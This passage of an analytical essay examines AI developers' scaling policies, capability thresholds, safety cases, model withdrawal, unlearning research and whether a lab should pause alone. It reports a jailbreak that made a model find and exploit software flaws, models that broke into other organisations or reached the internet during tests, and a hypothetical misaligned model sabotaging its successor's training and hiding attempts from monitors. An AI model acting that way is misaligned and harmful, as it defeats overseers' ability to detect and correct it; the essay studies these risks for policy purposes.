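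Two weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, although it wrote that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This sounds much like the wording Anthropic had just replaced, but it doesn't establish that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, which also required a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. A model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without helping them build such a weapon.

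The people who approved the new wording probably already knew a good deal about Mythos 5, since developers usually test a model for weeks before releasing it. That doesn't show that they changed the wording to keep the model from crossing the threshold. They might have realized from the same test results that "significantly help" was a poor description of what worried them, because even a good search tool helps an expert team significantly. Crossing the threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more uses and to warn governments, and would not have prevented the release.

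Anthropic could have removed much of the doubt by judging Mythos 5 under both wordings and publishing both results. It could also have explained the May change to the weapons threshold more fully. In its changelog, it wrote only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", whereas for the July change to the research threshold it described the case that had prompted the revision.

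### Learning, unclear concepts and pressure

Some of the revisions seem to come from ordinary experience with using the policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, listed placeholder tasks for testing autonomy. In a review of the first year, Anthropic reported that it had switched to tasks it considered better, and that on one reading the policy required a formal amendment first. Fixed tests go out of date quickly, and a company that can't replace them will end up measuring the wrong thing.

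Karnofsky, who led the work on the February 2026 rewrite, defends it on similar grounds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He always thought of the original policy as a first version. He has come to believe that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had expected, and that a bad one can take people away from more important safety work or lead them to satisfy the letter of a rule they think is unreasonable.

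The April and July changes are better explained by ambiguous wording than by learning. Anthropic could not have determined by experiment whether steady progress should count as dramatic acceleration, because that depends on what the company is worried about. The phrase had sounded clear, but as real cases came closer, Anthropic discovered that it had several meanings. When it announced the February rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its description of the harm behind the thresholds has also become less definite. In 2023, Anthropic meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model, but the current policy gives no figure.

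Karnofsky also attributes the change to the difficulty of meeting the old policy's security requirements. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the upper thresholds for weapons and research within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the company's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures". Staff knew how disruptive it would be to declare that a model had such a capability, which put pressure on them to conclude that it did not.

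This testimony is valuable because it comes from a company insider who supports the new policy, and it reflects badly on how the old one worked. But it is one person's account and does not establish that any particular judgement was wrong. Pressure of this kind does the most damage when a threshold is vague. An assessor who wants a convenient answer can reach it in good faith if the rule is whether a model helps "significantly", but would have to misreport the score if the rule were that the model must pass half the tasks on a list.

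### The critics' reading

Critics of the revisions fear that AI companies will do the wrong thing when safety becomes expensive. They value a commitment because it binds the company even then. If a company can rewrite a threshold as a model approaches it, the threshold gives outsiders little assurance. Karnofsky accepts this concern as fair but incomplete, and says Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that its policy bound it to stop under certain conditions.

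The critics can point to the timing of the changes. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders in May 2025, the month it first applied the standard. In February 2026, it removed the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after reporting that it was struggling to rule that level out. In May 2026, it reworded the novel-weapons threshold two weeks before publishing its judgement on Mythos 5. The critics can also point to who makes the decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two people make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

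The timing of the changes is weaker evidence than it seems. People tend to find the flaws in a definition when they first have to apply it, so a company that was honestly learning would also make many of its changes just before or after a difficult judgement. The direction of the changes is more informative, because a company that wanted to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would make its thresholds harder to reach. The table sorts the main changes to the two thresholds by direction.

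| Change | Effect on reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024: self-replication becomes a checkpoint | Harder |
| October 2024: AI research gets its own threshold | Easier |
| February 2026: the entry-level researcher disappears | Harder |
| April 2026: doubling researchers' productivity does not count | Harder |
| April 2026: replacing the whole research staff counts | Easier |
| May 2026: a model must substitute for scarce experts | Harder |
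| May 2026: damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough | Easier |
| July 2026: progress must be double the fastest past rate | Harder |

Five of the eight changes made a threshold harder to reach. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, there would still have been about a 36% chance of five or more going in that direction, so the count is very weak evidence of a trend. The changes also differ greatly in importance. And a company that started with deliberately cautious placeholders would mostly relax them as it learned more, whatever its motives.

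The critics have a stronger case about what a company must do once a model crosses a threshold. The March 2025 policy required Anthropic to have at least ASL-4 security if a model caused dramatic acceleration. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises research projects, better logging, alignment tests and published reports, and says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Anthropic argues that the old requirement might have been impossible for one company to meet. That may well be true, but outsiders had relied on Anthropic's promise to meet it.

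The November 2026 declaration is the best evidence against the simplest version of the critics' reading. Anthropic had made the research threshold harder to reach in July, yet announced four months later that it had been met. A company determined never to declare a crossing could have reworded the definition again or declined to make a forecast. But we should also expect the declaration if Karnofsky is right about pressure, because by then declaring a crossing committed the company to much less, which may partly explain why Anthropic became more candid. The public learned something important sooner than it might have under the old rules, but had less assurance about what would happen next.

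### From lists of controls to arguments

Under the old system, each AI Safety Level stood for a specific set of protections. Karnofsky's account of ASL-3 includes the best case for such fixed sets and a good case against them. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the old policy. Many teams had to work together to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them running cheaply, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests and make sure that partner companies used them too. People with other priorities helped because the requirement was clear and shared.

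The results for security were more mixed. Staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet but worries that the focus on stolen weights drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would help against a wide range of threats. Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some believed it had to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, while others thought it required less.

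Anthropic still uses the level names for protections it already has. For future models, it found a list of controls "overly rigid" and now says that at each threshold a developer should make a "strong argument" that certain people or systems will not cause a catastrophe. For known weapons, the argument has to cover individuals and relatively small teams. For novel weapons, it has to cover well-funded and well-staffed groups, and for automated research it extends to major states and the company's own insiders. The policy suggests what each argument will probably need, but a developer can use other means if they work.

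A developer arguing that a model is safe can use evidence that a capability threshold leaves out. Suppose testers find that a model is capable of serious sabotage. Under a pure capability threshold, they would only record that the model had crossed it. In a safety argument, the developer can also cite evidence about the model's propensities, the monitoring and code review around it, and the systems it can reach. If the developer estimates a 2% chance that the model is disposed to sabotage and a 5% chance that monitoring would miss an attempt, the chance that the model is disposed to sabotage and gets past the monitors is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. The developer can also remove one of the most dangerous opportunities for sabotage, without changing the model, by keeping it away from the code that trains its successors.

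This flexibility is also a weakness. The developer assumes that monitoring works equally well on every model. If a model disposed to sabotage had also learned to hide it, monitoring might miss half of its attempts, and the risk would be 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, ten times the developer's estimate. Both versions of the argument use the same test results and differ only in an assumption that a hurried or friendly reader could easily overlook.

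Other developers also rely on such arguments. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, includes safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI published a post on safety cases for training. These are harder to make than safety cases for release, because the model is still changing and nobody can yet test its final abilities. A developer must therefore base its case more on containment, monitoring and predictions about the finished model.

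### Who judges the arguments

Anthropic makes its arguments in its Risk Reports. The company must estimate the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, then assess the overall risk. It must also disclose notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous report and any goals it missed. If it relies on the claim that rivals' models pose much of the danger anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

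These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to leave out an awkward fact, but it may still remove material from the public version for reasons such as legal duties, trade secrets and public safety. Since an update in July 2026, it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. The same update narrowed the group of employees entitled to the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, which leaves fewer people able to notice a bad argument. Anthropic cited security as the reason for this change, because some of the information is both important to the risk assessment and highly sensitive.

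Outside reviewers are supposed to make up for this. Under Anthropic's policy, they must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions. They then publish their views on whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions were justified, and say where they disagree. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the reviewers and to request a review itself.

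However, an outside review is compulsory only if the trust requests one, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated R&D threshold. Fixed thresholds therefore still matter under the new system, because one of them helps determine when someone outside the company must check its arguments. By making that threshold harder to reach in July, Anthropic also made a compulsory review less likely, whether or not it intended to.

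The timing of a review also limits its influence. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later. It calls outside review an experiment, because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

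Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must supply these arguments and which arguments are good enough. Governments would agree on similar standards of evidence so that companies don't gain by moving to the most lenient country. Under the present policy, a reviewer who spotted the mistaken assumption in the sabotage example could publish the objection and recommend changes, but Anthropic's executives would still decide whether to continue.

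## What can be undone after a model crosses a threshold?

If executives decide that their argument for a model no longer holds, they can cut off customers' access to it within hours. But staff may still be using the model, its weights still exist, and people inside and outside the company still know how to build another.

### Five kinds of reversal

Ending public access is the easiest step as long as the model runs only on computers that the developer or its partners control. It stops new requests, but users keep the answers they already have, so it works better against an attacker who needs months of coaching than against one who needed a single answer. Keeping records helps a little. Anthropic stores customers' data from its Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and those records could also help it find out what someone obtained.

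Ending internal use means withdrawing employees' access and stopping any automated jobs that run the model. This matters most when the threshold concerns sabotage or automated research. OpenAI took this step when it deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. But code the model has already written stays in use until someone replaces it.

Deleting the weights also prevents future theft, but only if the developer finds every copy, including backups, versions saved during training and copies in partners' data centres. Deletion has a drawback for safety, because nobody can retest a deleted model to learn whether it had crossed a threshold. The developer can still rebuild the model from the same data and code. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that took 90 days would take 30 days on the same computers a year later.

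A developer could instead try to remove the dangerous capability and keep the rest of the model. This would do the least harm to customers, but it is technically the hardest to do well.

No one can erase the knowledge of how to build the model. A company can slow its spread by keeping the methods secret, but the company's researchers remember them and may move to a rival.

| What the developer reverses | How | What this restores | What it leaves in place |
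|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | Switch the model off for customers, or substitute a weaker one | Outsiders get no new help from this model | Answers users already have; internal use; the weights |
| Internal use | Withdraw staff access and stop automated jobs | The model gets no new chances to commit sabotage or speed up research | Code and later models that it has already influenced; the weights |
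| Possession of the weights | Delete every copy | Nobody can steal this model from the developer | Copies already stolen or published; the means to rebuild it |
| The capability | Retrain the model, or build a new one on filtered data | The model is less dangerous even if its safeguards fail | Older copies; the chance that someone teaches the skill again |
| Knowledge of how to build it | No known method | Nothing | What researchers and rivals have learned |

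### The steps in Anthropic's 2025 policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, covered what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance but were faster or simpler to introduce. For example, it could block some of the model's responses, make its automated monitoring more sensitive, or use a less capable model for a dangerous subject. To prevent theft, it could store the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve such measures, and had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

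Anthropic promised that if interim measures were not enough to protect the public, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. It could bring the model back once the safeguards met the standard. It also promised to delete the weights if the weakness was in security. The company thought it would rarely need to do either because interim protections were available.

The policy also limited further training. Until its security met the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic would not train another model at least as capable as the one that required that standard. Staff would track a new model's effective compute during training and pause if it reached the earlier model's level. They could resume once security met the standard, even if the safeguards for public use were unfinished. This makes sense if the main worry during training is that someone will steal the weights.

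Anthropic also promised to rehearse for emergencies, including a security incident involving weights and a severe jailbreak. Rehearsals are important because these steps depend on speed. Deleting the weights prevents their theft only if it happens before a break-in, because the developer cannot delete a stolen copy.

Anthropic's current policy lists plans for protections, research and reports for its four thresholds, but it lists no plans to withdraw a model. The company had to withdraw a model in June 2026 because of an order from outside the company.

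### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and disabled both models for every customer that evening.

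In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in the letter: a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about goods that might end up with foreign military intelligence services. According to Reuters reporting in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick linked this risk to China, Russia and other countries of concern.

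Lutnick did not explain what had prompted the concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it understood the cause to be a jailbreak. CNN learned that Amazon had reported the jailbreak, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

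Anthropic argued that this did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension deprived attackers of very little help they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

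An official could reply that on June 12 nobody knew how far the jailbreak might extend. A short suspension is easy to lift, but a successful attack may be irreversible. This is a reasonable argument for acting on incomplete evidence, but it would justify suspending a model over almost any jailbreak, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can prevent them all. The company warned that such a standard would halt new releases across the industry.

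The government eased the order in two steps. On June 26, it allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending a standoff that had lasted 18 days according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

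By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers the blocked requests instead. This fallback resembles an interim measure in the 2025 policy, and it kept the rest of Fable 5 available. However, the new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and faster notice of serious jailbreaks.

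The episode is good evidence that a company can quickly withdraw a widely used model and bring it back. It is weaker evidence about thresholds, because crossing a threshold did not trigger the order. The order also left the weights where they were and placed no nationality restriction on American staff.

The rule was about foreigners, but it also cut off Americans because Anthropic had no way to separate the two groups. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model from only some users or tasks has to build that ability before an emergency.

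A future government may not be able to use the same legal route. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department previously held that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. One Anthropic customer sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

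Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since begun drafting a framework to make it clearer when a jailbreak is serious. It scores how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on ability unlocked if weaker models could do the same work.

### Removing the capability

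Developers have two main ways to remove a dangerous skill from a model. They can filter texts on the subject out of the data before training the model, or they can retrain a finished model so that it no longer shows the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Once a model has crossed a threshold, unlearning is much cheaper than filtering because the developer doesn't have to train a new model from scratch.

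So far, though, unlearning has not lasted well. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best available unlearning methods could be undone within 16 steps of extra training, a tiny amount compared with training a new model.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why a skill that seems to have been removed from a model can return. The researchers trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. Its answers changed as intended, but a little more training brought the old skill back, so the skill must have survived underneath. When they instead trained a new model on the altered model's answers, it learned the good behaviour without the hidden skill. They also developed a version of this method that needs less computation. At its strongest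 setting, it removed the skill as durably as perfectly filtering the training data would, but it still took 60% to 80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch.

Filtering dangerous texts out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, describes models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on data without certain texts related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, over ten times more than models protected by earlier methods, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool.

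In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered individual tokens out of the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other skills. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. On medical text, their largest filtered model performed about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

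A developer can also train a model in a way that makes specific knowledge easier to remove later. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues confined most of what a model learned about biology to a dedicated group of its parameters, which they could then delete. Restoring the knowledge after deletion took seven times as many training steps as restoring it after a standard unlearning method.

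All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the figures may not apply to larger models. Filtering training data also suits some dangers better than others. A weapons programme depends partly on specialised facts, which a developer can try to keep out of the data. Hacking and automated research depend on the programming and reasoning skills that customers pay for, so it is hard to see what a developer could filter out without ruining the product.

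Even shallow unlearning can be useful while a developer keeps the model's weights private, because ordinary users can't retrain the model unless the developer lets them. It offers much less protection against someone who steals the weights, because they can retrain the model without the developer's permission.

### What nobody can recall

Once someone publishes or steals a model's weights, the developer cannot switch off or repair the copies. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 protects only the copies that Anthropic and its partners run, so a thief could run the model without it. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, stealing either would expose much the same abilities. In 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that a model with published weights might be unable to pass the company's test of resistance to misuse, because people can remove safeguards by further training.

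Methods spread less visibly, as researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to one another. Rivals can also train their models on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation, and they keep the answers they have collected even if the developer withdraws the model. Even from a bare announcement, competitors learn that a goal is achievable, so they can invest in it with less fear of wasting money.

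Sabotage by a misaligned model is harder still to undo. Anthropic's threshold for such systems concerns irreversible sabotage, which the company says "would generally mean unnoticed". If staff notice that a model has tampered with its successor's training, they can discard the successor and start again. Otherwise, the successor may help train and test the next model and pass the problem on to it.

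Suppose a company releases a new generation of its model every four months, and finds after three generations that the first model had corrupted the training of the second. Deleting the first model would not fix its successors. Staff would have to return to a version they were sure was uncorrupted and lose about a year of work. They would also have to check the code, data and safety tests that the suspect models had produced, without relying on those models. Comprehensive logs, which Anthropic plans for its automated R&D threshold, would make it easier to find where the damage began.

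A company that expects to need this kind of recovery has a reason to keep its old weights, because it could restart from a clean earlier model. But someone could steal any model it keeps. Encrypting the old weights and storing them away from the company's working systems reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### How soon a withdrawn capability returns

A developer can withdraw its own model, but other companies may soon offer the same ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index. With that lag, an open model would match Fable 5, which was released on June 9, in early October. The 18-day suspension took up about 15% of those four months. A rival closed model could match Fable 5 sooner, although its developer could at least add safeguards.

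The four-month figure depends on how researchers measure the gap. Epoch also put the gap at 8 points on the index, which would take more than six months to cover at Epoch's earlier estimate of 15 points' growth a year. The two figures can differ because scores jump when companies release new models. Epoch reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction to Epoch's estimate would give a lag of nearly eight months. The analysis also cautions that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which makes them look worse on private benchmarks than they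 are.

An average over many skills is weak evidence about any particular danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The lag in virology could be longer or shorter than the lag in general ability. A model may also cross a threshold during training, so a developer that notices early and keeps the model private could have more time than we would estimate by counting from its release date.

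The value of a few months depends on what people do with them. If a country needs a year to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, a four-month lag covers a third of that time and an eight-month lag covers two thirds.

The earlier example, which uses invented numbers, shows why that work matters. With its safeguards, Model A added 0.04 successful attacks a year, so withdrawing it for four months would prevent about 0.013 attacks. An open model with the same ability and no safeguards would add two a year, cancelling that gain in about two and a half days. Screening that stopped four in five of those attacks would prevent 1.6 a year, whichever company's model the attackers used.

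## Would a developer stop, and would stopping alone lower the risk?

Withdrawing a model or declining to build one achieves little if another company soon offers the same ability. A developer that stops training delays its own next model, but it may not delay the danger if its rivals continue. That is why the companies that promised to stop wrote exceptions into their policies.

### The promises and their exceptions

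Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI notes that this implied the company would pause if it thought the risks were too high.

The promise always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help with the defence. In the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

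The second exception is much easier to meet, because a competitor with similar models and weaker safeguards is fairly normal in a crowded industry, while an actor on the verge of destroying the world would be extraordinary. Anthropic could therefore have set its commitment aside just when keeping it would hurt the company most.

OpenAI included a similar exception in its April 2025 framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is adjusting them, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Outsiders can at least see whether a rival has released a model, whereas Anthropic's exception could depend on a prediction about a model that nobody outside the rival company had seen.

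METR had suggested a more demanding exception in 2023, which Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under it, a company that kept scaling because of its rivals would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky says he wanted such policies to push companies to build safeguards quickly and to give regulators tested practices to copy. He says he never meant them to make responsible companies slow down while others carried on.

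Many people understood the policy differently. One commenter on Karnofsky's post reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Replying to similar complaints, Karnofsky said that they probably contained some truth, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what. If even employees thought the company had to stop at a threshold, outsiders could reasonably have relied on the thresholds as a safeguard.

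### What version 3 changed

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the language that implied a pause from its policy and turned its most expensive safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones, whereas it now starts with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

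Anthropic promises to delay its work in some cases, mainly when it has a significant lead. It also promises to make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and they would cost about the same. Karnofsky considers these promises statements of intent and doesn't expect them to solve the problem of competition. He explains that companies know little about one another's safeguards and even less about models that rivals use only internally. He worries that a stricter rule, such as pausing unless rivals could be shown to have a given safeguard, might force a costly stop that nobody thought was useful.

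That uncertainty also weakens the promise to delay. A company that can't see its rivals' unreleased models will rarely be sure it has a significant lead, and even if it is, it has promised to wait only while the lead lasts. GovAI adds that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the modest commitments it still makes unconditionally.

GovAI nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably than it had at first. In its view, Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. GovAI preferred dropping it openly, because planning to use the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Karnofsky also feared that if Anthropic used the exception and nobody reacted, other companies would learn that they could abandon commitments that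 became inconvenient.

### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic's argument has four premises: its rivals would continue if it stopped, those rivals are less careful, Anthropic lowers the overall risk by staying among the leaders, and a pause would not persuade governments or other companies to act.

Karnofsky is confident about the first premise. He believes at least some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer that all sides stop but each side gains by continuing, because he thinks some companies don't want a joint stop at all. GovAI, by contrast, treats the situation as a collective action problem. The difference affects the remedy, because companies that all want to slow down might do so by agreement, while a company that doesn't want to will probably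 have to be forced by law. GovAI concludes that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should campaign harder for regulation.

Events in 2026 fit both views to some extent. Anthropic kept releasing new models while OpenAI was pausing parts of its training, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions. But both companies slowed some of their work in those months, which they probably would not have done if they thought caution only helped their competitors.

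A commenter on Karnofsky's post disputed the second premise, arguing that a company is careful because of what it does, so a careful company that decides to move as fast as a careless one is no longer careful. This is too strong if the first company still tests more thoroughly and guards its models better at the same speed. But the objection does show that Anthropic can't just assume it is more careful than other developers. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests.

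The third premise is that a company can do good by staying at the front. Anthropic says that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Amodei describes one way a leading company can influence others. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that leading the field also speeds it up.

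Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws other companies into both the race for better safety practices and the race for superhuman AI. He thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate, so spreading them doesn't justify drawing companies into the race for superhuman AI. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can influence others without being in first place. That admission considerably weakens the case against a short pause. To defend its premise about influence, Anthropic would have to show that it would lose most of its influence if it delayed by a few months, not merely that leaders have more influence than followers.

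The fourth premise depends on how people would react. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused today to raise the alarm, it would look deluded, while its rivals would be energised and probably find it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that a proposal for everybody to slow down is most credible when it comes from the company in front, since nobody can accuse that company of proposing it because it is losing. GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted wider action. It doubts that people would react as strongly to a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then explains why it is continuing.

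Other commenters objected that Karnofsky treated political will as outside Anthropic's control. They argued that Anthropic helps to shape it and that the company's chief executive could say publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. One also argued that if nobody can measure the risk well enough to convince others, no developer knows what is safe to build, which is a reason for more caution. I find this last objection hard to answer on grounds of safety alone. Karnofsky's reply has to be that caution by one company doesn't reduce the total danger, so the argument again depends on the first three premises.

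Karnofsky thinks one developer pausing alone could be right in circumstances that might plausibly arise, and he has written a private document about them. He won't turn this into a commitment because he doubts he can describe the circumstances precisely enough in advance. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its capability thresholds.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leading developer would reach a dangerous capability in six months and its closest rival would reach it in ten. The leader considers pausing for three months or nine. The table shows how long each pause would delay the capability's first appearance anywhere, and how far ahead of or behind its rival the leader would then be.

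| What the rival does | Leader pauses for three months | Leader pauses for nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 3 months later; leader 1 month ahead | 4 months later; leader 5 months behind |
| Speeds up and arrives two months sooner | 2 months later; leader 1 month behind | 2 months later; leader 7 months behind |
| Pauses for as long as the leader | 3 months later; leader 4 months ahead | 9 months later; leader 4 months ahead |

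If the rival carries on, the leader can delay the capability by at most four months, the length of its lead. Pausing for longer would put the leader behind the rival without delaying the capability any further. A rival that depends on copying the leader's methods would behave more like the one in the last row, because it would have nothing new to copy.

Suppose that the leader has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe when it reaches the capability, and that safety work during either pause would cut this to 0.5%. Suppose also that the rival's chance is 3% if it gets there first, but 2% if it gets there second and can use the leader's safety methods. Because these probabilities are small, we can add them to approximate the total risk.

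Without a pause, the total risk is 1% + 2% = 3%. If the rival continues at the same pace, a three-month pause lowers the total to 0.5% + 2% = 2.5%, while a nine-month pause raises it to 0.5% + 3% = 3.5%. If the rival speeds up, the three-month pause also raises the total to 3.5%, because the leader no longer arrives first.

If the rival would instead ignore the leader's safety methods, its chance is 3% whoever arrives first. The total is then 4% without a pause and 3.5% with either pause, so even the nine-month pause lowers the risk. The rival is three times as dangerous as the unpaused leader, but that is no reason for the leader to continue, because the rival will reach the capability anyway. The case for continuing depends on how much safer the leader makes its rival by arriving first. In this example, a nine-month pause is worthwhile if arriving first would lower the rival's chance by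 less than half a percentage point.

The calculation leaves out what other people could do with the extra months, such as making DNA suppliers screen their orders. It also leaves out the possibility that a leading developer could use the capability to defend against a careless rival, which would be a reason to reach it first.

AI developers' leads seem to be short. Amodei says that a few months often separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). A leading developer could probably pause for a few weeks without losing its lead. The argument against stopping alone applies much more strongly to pauses of a year or more, which Karnofsky thought the old security requirements might have forced on Anthropic.

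### The pauses of 2026

When he defended the new policy in February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not expect a scaling policy to make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. Over the following nine months, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed parts of their work at least eight times.

| When | What stopped | Trigger | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Incident: the attack on Hugging Face | In stages, after separate checks |
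| August 7 | OpenAI's work on Astra that lacked stricter security | Threshold: OpenAI could not rule out Critical | In stages; much was still paused on August 18 |
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Both | After two weeks |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both | August 28 |
| Summer | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Probably incidents: breaches during tests | The training environments after several weeks |
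| September 20 | OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | Incident: a research model reached the internet | October 1 |
| September | OpenAI's planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's behaviour in internal tests | Never; GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in November |
| November | Anthropic's training of its next frontier model | Neither, according to Amodei | Planned for January 2027 |

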